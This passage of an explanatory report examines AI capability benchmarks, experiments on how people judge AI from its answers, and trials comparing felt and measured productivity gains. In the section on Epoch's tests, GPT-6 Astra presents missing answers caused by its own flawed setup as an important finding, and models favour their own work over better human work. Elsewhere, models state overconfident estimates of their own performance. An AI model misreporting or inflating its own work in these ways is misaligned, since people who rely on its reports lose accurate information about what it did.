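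METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, where the models did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and the researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and said the results did not surprise him.

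Even so, the models had improved. METR rated test designs by newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier such work had been "clearly below the bar". These ratings are hard to turn into a rate of progress, because nobody knows whether the gap between "borderline" and "useful" is as large as the one the models have just crossed. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

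Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check and is improving quickly at nearly all of them, with research taste and creative writing among the possible exceptions. In his view, whether a machine can check work is a matter of degree. For example, software can't tell whether the newsletter writer's help pages are pleasant to read, but it can test whether the links work, and the company can count how many customers still ask for help after reading them. Todd expects the usual training methods to work on such tasks but to take longer.

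Todd's distinction is sound, and METR's ratings fit it. It is harder to know how far behind AI is on these tasks and how long it will take to catch up. A forecast of "a couple of years" depends on improvements continuing at about the same pace, and the evidence on tasks like test design consists of a few ratings.

### Tests on real jobs

Another approach is to give AI work that somebody needs. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own employees' tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

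A score of 65% doesn't mean the models did 65% of the job, because the requirements they met may have been the easy ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Someone who knew the subject would have had to notice the error and run the experiment again. Hong and colleagues wrote that they would have rejected or revised the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it.

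Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including two newer ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch's general capability index. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, so the result also depends on which people Epoch compares the models with.

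The finding that no model met the standard on any task partly reflects which tasks Epoch kept in the test. Before the October results, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails, however much of the staff's work AI takes over.

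The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients have already paid people to complete, in fields such as animation, architecture and product design. Human graders decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In Anthropic's results from 9 November 2026, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%.

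People grade the projects in the index, so it is some of the best evidence that AI has improved at more than work that can be graded automatically. In 13 months, AI went from failing nearly every project to succeeding at two in five. But freelance projects are easier to hand over than many office tasks because they come with written instructions and the necessary files. A model can do well on the index without being able to find out what a colleague wants or which half-finished document is the right one.

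Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thought this difference was large enough to make METR's graph badly misleading. He used figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their own employees' work. METR hadn't measured all the models, so he estimated their horizons from Epoch's index. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-work figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His numbers imply that OpenAI's models could reliably do only tasks that take an employee about 12 minutes. He also found that this figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's graph would predict.

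OpenAI itself reported that its models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original set, as Newsroom America notes, so the gap is real, but its size is less certain. Naam responds to critics who say that Epoch's index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons, that Anthropic's models may be further ahead, and that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible.

The two measures also count hours differently. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's employees already know theirs. The programmer could fix a fault in the company's billing code in 12 minutes because he wrote the code, while a freelancer might need eight hours to find the right file. An agent that fixed the fault would have done a 12-minute task by OpenAI's measure and an eight-hour task by METR's. This difference could explain much of the 33-fold gap, but probably not the slower growth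 that Naam found, unless employees had begun giving AI harder work.

### Quoting the tests honestly

The programmer could tell his colleague that the length of software tasks the best models can complete half the time has recently been growing about tenfold a year. She could reply that none of six leading models did any of Epoch's tasks as well as an employee should. Both claims are true, and they don't conflict, because his is about how fast AI is improving on tasks that software can grade, while hers is about what it can do now on a research group's own work.

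To avoid misleading each other, he would need to include "software" and "half the time", and she would need to mention that Epoch had already dropped a task because AI could do it. Old figures can also mislead. On 8 November 2026, a reader commented on the post by Hong and colleagues that the best agent had completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. That figure had been correct a year earlier, but the day after the comment, Anthropic published the result of 41.3%.

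The choice of model also matters, because no single one is best at everything. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. A mathematician and a programmer could therefore name different models as the strongest and both be right.

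People can also honestly describe the same new model differently depending on how hard their work is. Fable 5.2 succeeded on about twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz enthusiastically recommended Fable 5.2 for long and difficult tasks, but wrote that for "a thousand household uses" it would not be noticeably better than Opus 5.5.

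## Experiments on how people judge AI from its answers

Few people can run a benchmark, so they judge AI much as they would judge a new colleague, by giving it a few tasks and guessing how it would do on others. The newsletter writer wouldn't trust her assistant with the company's accounts because she has seen it get dates wrong. The programmer has seen an agent move a database, so he expects it could manage the tax return. Neither has seen AI do the job in question. They both assume that how well a system does one task is evidence of how well it would do another.

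### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, gave this kind of assumption a name, the human generalization function, and wrote it as b(x | x′, f). Here f is the model, x′ is a question that a person has seen it answer, and x is a question that the person hasn't seen it answer. The value of b is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will get x right. Before seeing any answer, the person already had some belief about x, written b(x | f), so the effect of seeing the answer is:

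change in belief = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

Suppose the newsletter writer thinks her assistant has a 70% chance of knowing when the telephone was invented. It then gets the date of the first moon landing wrong, and she lowers her estimate to 55%, a change of −0.15. If her estimate of its chance of writing a decent limerick stays at 80%, the change for that task is zero.

Vafa and his co-authors collected 18,972 judgements like these from paid online participants. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then gave a new estimate for the original one. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of AI tests and ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Participants didn't know which model they were judging.

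When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimate. To avoid collecting thousands of unchanged estimates, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and mostly used those pairs. One answer therefore affects what people expect of another more often in the full set of judgements than it would with random pairs.

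BERT ranked a pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs above a pair that hadn't about 81% of the time. A simple rule that considered only whether the model's first answer was right did so 60% of the time, or 69% if it also considered whether both questions came from the same task. People therefore seem to share a sense of which questions are related, based on what the questions are about. For example, BERT predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would probably change people's expectations about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television comedy would not affect their expectations about arithmetic.

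Wrong answers also had more influence than right ones. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that a wrong answer would change someone's belief, compared with 32% for a right answer. A user who sees equal numbers of right and wrong answers may therefore change her mind more often because of the wrong ones.

### When a better model fits expectations worse

People can be worse at guessing what a model can do when the model is more capable. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn before it. Someone who tries the first model sees that it only does arithmetic and uses it for nothing else, but someone who sees the second solve a multivariable calculus problem assumes it can do all of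 mathematics.

If the first user asks 100 arithmetic questions, every answer is right. If the second asks 100 questions of each of the three kinds, 200 answers are right and 100 are wrong. The second model can do everything the first can and more, but its user could still be worse off, depending on how much harm the wrong answers do.

To take account of that harm, the researchers scored eight models with a formula in which y is 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the belief that it will:

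score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

The score is high when people expect success on questions the model gets right and failure on those it gets wrong. The number α sets how much wrong answers count. With α = 1, the formula suits someone who uses AI whenever it is more likely than not to be right, and with α = 99, it suits someone who wants to be 99% sure. The researchers averaged the scores over 500 random pairs of questions, using BERT's estimates of people's beliefs, and scaled the results to run from 0 to 1.

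| Model | User needs 50% confidence | User needs 90% confidence | User needs 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, matched people's expectations best when mistakes had minor consequences and worst when they had very serious ones. The paper concludes that large models can give people false confidence.

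The evidence for the second half of that result is weak. In the last column, the best and worst of the eight models differ by only 0.013. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people were about the questions a model got wrong. The scaling also gives a model no credit for getting fewer questions wrong, so a cautious user might still be much better off with GPT-4 than with Alpaca. The result suggests that GPT-4's mistakes were no easier to predict than a weak model's, even though it made fewer.

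All eight models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers expected people's assumptions to change as they learned more about AI, and recommended repeating the survey over time. Participants saw only one answer before revising an estimate, whereas someone who uses AI every day sees hundreds.

### Easy mistakes and hard successes

People give some mistakes more weight than others, and they have good reason to when judging other people. Suppose a company is hiring a bookkeeper and thinks each candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong bookkeeper gets an easy task wrong 2% of the time, and a weak one 20%. Out of 1,000 strong candidates and 1,000 weak ones, 20 strong and 200 weak would fail the task. A candidate who fails it therefore has about a 9% chance of being strong (20 in 220).

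If strong candidates fail a hard task 50% of the time and weak ones fail it 90% of the time, then 500 of 1,000 strong candidates and 900 of 1,000 weak ones would fail. A candidate who fails therefore has a 500 in 1,400 chance of being strong, or about 36%. The same method works for successes.

| Task | Chance of being strong after a success | Chance of being strong after a failure |
|---|---|---|
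| Easy | 55% | 9% |
| Hard | 83% | 36% |

The company's opinion of a candidate falls most when the candidate fails an easy task and rises most when they succeed at a hard one. This is sensible because a person who can do the hard tasks in a field can nearly always do the easy ones. A bookkeeper who can't add up a column of figures, for example, probably can't do the harder parts of the job either.

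When an AI system gets an easy question wrong, the cause often has little bearing on its harder work. ChatGPT became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because it processes text in chunks rather than letter by letter, which has little to do with its ability to write a program. Suppose a strong AI system gets such questions wrong 15% of the time and a weak one 20%. After one mistake, the chance that the system is the strong one falls from 50% to 15 in 35, or about 43%. Someone who did the same calculation with the failure rates for bookkeepers would wrongly put it at 9%.

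Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people make this error. They first called the habit "performance anthropomorphism", and later "human projection". It means predicting how well AI will do a task from how hard the task is for people. In their model, people perceive the difficulty of a task for AI as a mixture:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

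Someone with λ = 0 judges AI without considering what people find hard, and someone with λ = 1 assumes that exactly the same tasks are hard for AI as for people.

In the experiment, researchers gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and to adults recruited online. ChatGPT got 82% right and the average adult 67%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems however hard adults found them, a pattern that no adult in the study showed.

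Other participants then predicted the results, 911 for ChatGPT and 222 for a randomly chosen person, and earned small bonuses for accuracy. Those judging ChatGPT gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. Its real success rate was about the same on both, and they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Predictions about people fell even more steeply, from 85% to 30%, so participants didn't treat ChatGPT exactly like a person. Dreyfuss and Raux think part of the difference arose because participants expected a machine to be better at mathematics in general.

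Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and revised their prediction for another. As in the bookkeeper example, success on a hard problem raised their predictions more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered them more than failure on a hard one. The experiment's estimates imply that seeing ChatGPT solve one of the hardest problems instead of one of the easiest added about 13 percentage points to the average increase. Seeing it fail one of the easiest instead of one of the hardest added only about five points to the average decrease. People made the predicted error, but it was much smaller than the error of someone who used the bookkeeper's failure rates for ChatGPT.

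Judging AI by what people find hard is sometimes reasonable. On software tasks, models succeed less often when the task takes people longer, and METR's time horizons depend on this pattern. GPT-3.5's results on school mathematics are also weak evidence about current models. Dreyfuss and Raux agree that the model was old but argue that the mismatch persists, citing later research in which agents struggled with tasks people find simple. Their participants' error would shrink on tasks where the same things are hard for people and AI, and grow where AI's [uneven capability] was most pronounced.

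### All or nothing

The same habit could help split people into enthusiasts and doubters. Imagine a manager who has easy and hard jobs to hand out and assumes that jobs that are hard for people are also hard for AI. If she sees AI outperform her staff at the hard jobs, she concludes it must be better at the easy ones too, and gives it everything. If it does worse than her staff at the easy jobs, she concludes it must also be worse at the hard ones, and gives it nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, under the assumptions of their model, someone with λ = 1 never settles on using AI for only one kind of job, even if that would be best. A person who gives AI nothing also never sees evidence that would change her mind.

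They tested part of this prediction with 117 people, who over 60 rounds assigned mathematics problems to either a person or an AI system and saw whether the answer was right. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66% of both. Half the participants were shown the system as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing, and the other half were shown it as a "black box".

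At the end, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to give AI only the hard ones, and 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group did so. Another 34% of the Morgan group and 15% of the black-box group gave AI all the problems. Making a system seem human apparently encouraged people to expect it to have a human pattern of strengths.

People in an earlier, larger sample of 309 also gave AI everything less often when it was a black box, but they weren't more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of them misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they labelled the problems more clearly for the second sample. Only that second sample, of 117 people, made the best choice more often, so the result needs repeating.

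In each group, about nine in ten participants either chose the best option or gave everything to AI, so the experiment produced few doubters. Those who gave everything to AI lost little, since they could expect 13.2 correct answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best choice and 10.1 for using no AI. The model's account of people who reject AI altogether is plausible, but this experiment offers little evidence for it.

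### One silly answer

Dreyfuss and Raux would expect mistakes like the one OpenAI's voice mode made on the car-wash question to damage people's opinion of AI. They tested this outside mathematics with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData, a parenting website founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey chooses from answers that people have already checked, so its advice is generally sound, but it sometimes picks a good answer to a question the user didn't ask.

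The researchers searched real conversations for pairs of useless answers to the same question, where one mistake was more understandable than the other. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might be told where to install one, or which brands of baby food to buy. A person might easily have made the first mistake. Other parents rated the answers in advance to confirm that both were equally useless and that one was less reasonable.

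The participants were 905 people who were parents or expected to become parents. Each saw three useful answers from Dewey and then two useless ones. For some participants, both useless answers were reasonable mistakes, and for the rest, both were unreasonable. The unreasonable mistakes reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust in it by 75% more. When participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen reasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones.

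The researchers also recorded who used Dewey in the next three weeks. The shares were 3.3% and 1.3%, or about 15 people and six. These numbers are too small to show how large the effect is, but the difference is in the same direction as the difference in which link people chose.

This is the best evidence here that a silly mistake can lower people's opinion of a system more than it lowers the system's usefulness, which is one of the explanations that users' own accounts suggested. The two groups saw equally useless answers, so the difference came from how strange the mistakes looked. However, Dewey only matches questions to existing answers, and participants watched other people's conversations. Someone who has used a chat assistant successfully for a year may be more forgiving.

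The car-wash mistake was a fair sign that the voice mode was weak, but not that OpenAI's coding agent was. People who argue about "AI" often judge one product by another's mistakes. The experiments didn't test this, because participants always judged the system whose answers they had seen.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

All these inferences depend on knowing whether the answer was right. Participants in the experiments knew because the researchers told them or the mistake was obvious. Ordinary users often have only the answer itself to go on.

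Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, which for a multiple-choice question was the probability it assigned to the option it chose. Users normally don't see this probability. The paper later appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence. UC Irvine (2025) quotes Steyvers as describing "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

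Calibration is how well confidence matches accuracy. If someone is well calibrated, 80% of the answers they are 80% sure of are right. To measure calibration error, the researchers grouped answers by confidence, found the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged those differences, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a person is 90% sure of 30 answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% sure of ten others, of which half are right. Their calibration error is 30/40 × 0.3 + 10/40 × 0 = 0.225. The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's.

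Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If 60% of answers are right, someone who is 60% sure of each answer is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which are right.

The 301 participants, all in the United States, judged answers from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions, or from a small version of GPT-4o to trivia questions. People's confidence in the answers was much less well calibrated than the models' own. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by being too confident. Given one right answer and one wrong one, people's confidence would rank them correctly only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 75% to 78% for the models' own confidence. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations didn't convey it.

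Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, but no better at telling whether it was right. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. Someone who judges AI by how fluent and thorough its answers are may therefore trust it more without learning anything about its accuracy.

The researchers had the models begin some explanations with "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure", and people adjusted their confidence accordingly. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's real confidence. But participants' own answers to the questions didn't become more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but usually didn't know a better one.

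The study probably makes people look more overconfident than they are in daily life. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. A participant used to a chatbot that is usually right would have overestimated these models for that reason alone. This doesn't affect the finding about discrimination, because the ability to rank answers doesn't depend on how many are right overall. But participants couldn't look anything up, and most had no expertise in the subjects. The programmer can test his agent's code, and he may learn far more from the tests than from the agent's explanation.

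Two honest people could therefore form different opinions of the same assistant because only one of them checks its answers. Suppose it gets 90 out of 100 dates right. The newsletter writer checks them all, finds ten mistakes, and says the assistant is often wrong. Her colleague in sales checks none, so he notices no mistakes and says it has always been reliable.

Asking an assistant how sure it is may not reveal whether its answer is right. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Jason Bittel describes a 2025 study in which people and four language models estimated how well they would do at tasks such as trivia questions and predicting the Academy Awards. Both groups tended to be overconfident. This is compatible with the results of Steyvers and colleagues, because a model's internal probabilities can be more informative than the confidence it states when asked.

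### Knowing about AI and wanting to use it

In seven studies, reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it. Most people expect the opposite. The researchers polled four groups, and between 64% and 74% of each expected people who knew more about AI to be keener. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company would have marketed AI products to customers who knew more about AI.

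Most of the studies measured AI literacy, meaning what people actually know about AI, with multiple-choice tests. In one, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test, saw an essay by ChatGPT, and rated how much they would rely on such a tool for four writing assignments, on a five-point scale from not using it to submitting its work unchanged. Each additional correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, so a student who got ten more questions right would give a rating about half a point lower on average. In another study of 401 online workers, those who scored lower on a different test reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

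The researchers argue that people who know less about AI are more interested in it because it seems more magical to them. Someone who thinks that predicting whether a joke is funny requires a sense of humour may be in awe of a machine that can do it, while someone who knows that the machine is matching patterns will be less amazed. In a study of 1,000 people, feelings of magic and awe statistically accounted for the link between lower literacy and greater interest in AI. In another, of 1,006 people, the link held for tasks that seem to need human qualities, but for other tasks, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it.

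In the study of 1,000 people, those with lower AI literacy rated AI as less capable and were more afraid of its effect on humanity, but were still more interested in using it. Frequent use is therefore a poor sign that someone thinks AI is powerful, and a person who thinks it very capable may have little desire to use it. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) raises the concern that emphasising the "magic" of AI could make customers overestimate what it can do. That could happen, but the customers in this research who found AI most magical were also less impressed by its capability.

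None of the seven studies assigned people to learn about AI, so they can't show that learning about it reduces anyone's enthusiasm. Careless answers could also explain part of the link in the survey of online workers. A participant who clicked at random would do badly on the test and also appear to use tools most people have never tried. An attention check at the start reduced this problem but may not have removed it. The result among undergraduates eases this concern, because it held whether or not the researchers excluded the 42% who failed such a check.

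The evidence is also fairly old. The oldest data come from a survey in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which covered 27 of the countries the researchers compared. The researchers submitted their paper in May 2024, when few people had an AI agent that could do a day's work. Experts may now feel more awe than they did then, or everyone else may feel less.

### Folk theories of chat assistants

People who have never studied how AI works still have ideas about it, and those ideas affect what they conclude from its answers. Lin calls these ideas folk theories, which are informal explanations that people use to understand a technology and decide how to treat it. Experts can hold them too, alongside their technical knowledge. For example, some people think a chat assistant remembers everything they have told it, and others think it remembers nothing. A model doesn't learn from a conversation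 while it is in use, but the product around it may store notes and add them to later conversations.

User studies that Lin cites found that people confuse generating text with searching for it. In *A Survey of AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers*, Aji, Amriani and colleagues (2026) found the same confusion when they asked 132 teachers what ChatGPT does between receiving an instruction and giving an answer. They ran the survey between September and November 2025.

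| Kind of explanation | Share of teachers |
|---|---|
| Vague, such as that it processes the instruction and replies | 69.2% |
| It searches the internet or a database | 21.5% |
| Technical terms, such as "tokenization" | 4.6% |
| It learns the user's habits | 4.6% |

The idea of searching is partly right, although the researchers classed it as a misconception. Many chat assistants can search the web and use the results in their answers. The vague answers are also weak evidence of misunderstanding, since many people would describe a car's engine just as vaguely. The researchers recruited teachers through their own contacts, so the percentages may not apply to other Indonesian teachers, let alone to users elsewhere.

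An assistant can give different answers to the same question, because the model gives probabilities for what could come next and the software usually picks from them partly at random. If the newsletter writer believes that the assistant looks up every answer, they might still assume that a wrong date comes from a bad source and that anyone else who asks will get the same date. If the assistant gets a question right 90% of the time, about one in ten people who ask it will see a mistake that the others don't. Each of them could report their answer accurately and think the others were exaggerating.

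Lin describes a related folk theory, that AI produces "the average of the internet" and is therefore bound to be bland. But developers often set assistants up to write cautiously, so the blandness is partly a product choice. If the newsletter writer believes the theory, she has little reason to try different instructions or another model.

### Underestimating exponential growth

A person who judged every answer correctly could still misjudge the rate of progress. People tend to extend a trend in a straight line even when it is growing exponentially, which psychologists call exponential-growth bias. Suppose an agent's time horizon has been one hour, then two, then four at six-month intervals. Someone who expects it to keep gaining two hours every six months will predict 12 hours in two years, but if the horizon keeps doubling, it will reach 64 hours.

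*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI "may be another example of humanity not understanding the exponential function". The hypothesis is reasonable, but the paper doesn't test it. Researchers could test it directly by showing people past results for AI, asking them to predict later ones, and checking whether their predictions followed a straight line. They would also need to ask for predictions about the growth of something like savings or bacteria, to see whether people do any worse with AI.

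Forecasting contests offer indirect evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest run in 2021 by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Professional forecasters predicted AI's scores on two difficult tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. Progress was much faster than they expected, and they underestimated it again in a follow-up contest for 2023. AI experts underestimated it by even more.

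Those mistakes don't necessarily come from exponential-growth bias. A test score can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep growing exponentially, and a forecast can be too low for many other reasons. Cotra's forecast for 2026 was too low even though she started from an exponential trend and raised it.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts of AI's time horizon at the end of 2026 also look more exponential than linear. If the record time horizon at 80% success had kept doubling at METR's average rate for 2019 to 2025, it would have reached about 3.7 hours, not far above the median forecasts of all three groups. These forecasters seem to have expected doubling to continue at roughly the old rate and missed that it had sped up.

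Expecting exponential growth can also be a mistake if growth is about to slow. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argued in February that METR's data fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, and that the fastest growth was already over. METR's November update counts against this, since it reported a doubling time of only 3.6 months. But the paper mainly aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are, and the early part of an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential one. The newsletter writer can therefore understand doubling and still doubt that it will continue.

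## Trials comparing felt and measured gains from AI

Researchers have timed people at work and compared the results with those people's own estimates of how much time AI saved them. The estimates were often wrong, and one group of experienced programmers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

### METR's 2025 trial

That result comes from the METR study that Marcus cited against Shumer, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 16 programmers who worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. On average, the programmers had contributed to their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

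Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task, so nobody could save the easy tasks for AI. The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI available and 110 without.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, the developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant and agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These were frontier models in early 2025, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of only about an hour and the tasks took two hours on average.

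METR measured the effect of AI as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative number means AI saved time. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. It gave them a detailed description of the trial and offered to pay more for accurate predictions.

| | Change in time with AI | A job that takes 100 minutes without AI |
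|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' belief after the trial | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The programmers were wrong about the difference AI would make, but they were good at predicting which jobs would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.59 with the time they took without AI and 0.64 with AI, where 1 would be a perfect match.

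A simple comparison of average times gave an even larger slowdown, of 34%. By chance, though, the jobs with AI were slightly harder, judging by the programmers' forecasts before the coin toss. METR corrected for this with the equation:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the programmer could use it and 0 if not, so β compares jobs with and without AI that the programmer had expected to take equally long. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, and a β of about 0.17 means jobs took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from +2% to +39%, so the trial is reasonable evidence that AI slowed these programmers down, but weak evidence of how much.

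Screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One programmer spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem, then threw away all its changes and did the job without AI.

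### Objections and METR's replies

One objection is that the programmers weren't skilled at using AI. Nearly all had used chat assistants, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR replied that it had trained them, that AI slowed those with Cursor experience about as much as the others, and that nobody clearly improved over the first 50 hours. The only programmer who had reported more than 50 hours of practice worked faster with AI, which suggested that long practice might help. But after publication, a second programmer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had more than 100 hours. AI had slowed that programmer down, and the average effect for the two was about zero.

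The programmers might also have done more thorough work when they had AI. With it, they wrote 47% more code for each hour they had expected a job to take, although this difference could be due to chance and longer code isn't always better. Those who said AI had led them to expand their jobs lost less time than the rest, though they should have lost more if extra work caused the slowdown. But METR relied on the programmers' own reports for this comparison, and left the question open.

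METR had better answers to doubts about its measurements. The programmers reported their own times, but on the jobs with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings and 24% when measured by the reported times. The slowdown was 21% when METR left out everyone who had failed to finish an assigned job.

The most important limitation, which METR and its critics both acknowledged, is the choice of people and projects. AI slowed the programmers more on the kinds of job they knew best. They also relied on knowledge of their projects that nobody had written down, so AI couldn't use it. One programmer who was new to a tool thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Becker and colleagues warned readers not to conclude that AI failed to help most programmers, or that later models wouldn't help the ones in the study.

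The programmers may have used AI for reasons besides saving time. After the trial, 69% of them kept using Cursor, and some said that work took less effort with AI. Someone who finishes the day less tired may believe that the work went faster.

People can also underestimate what AI does for them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Freelancers who used Copilot to write a simple web server finished 56% faster, but thought they had gained only about 35%. The two groups gave fairly similar estimates even though the real effects were far apart. Perhaps people guess a moderate gain whatever the actual effect, though two trials are too few to establish that.

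More often, people's impressions seem too favourable. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on programmers' productivity, found more neutral and negative results in studies with objective measurements than in studies of how productive people felt.

### A second trial that people wouldn't join

METR began another trial in August 2025, when programmers had better models and many were starting to use agents such as Claude Code. It recruited 57 programmers, including ten from the original trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results but calls them unreliable.

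| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| New trial, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference. METR thought AI was probably helping programmers more than it had a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

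The trial required people to do about half their tasks without AI, and many were no longer willing to. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it easier to refuse.

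Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take five hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take 4.8 hours each and the other two take half an hour each. AI cuts the total from 50 hours to 39.4, a saving of 21%. If the programmer leaves the two jobs that AI speeds up most out of the trial, it will measure a saving of only 4%.

Losing the people who benefit most from AI would have a similar effect, and so would unfinished jobs. Some programmers were less likely to finish a job when a coin flip assigned them to do it without AI, and one finished none of those jobs. If they gave up on the longest ones, the jobs they did finish would make work without AI look faster than it was.

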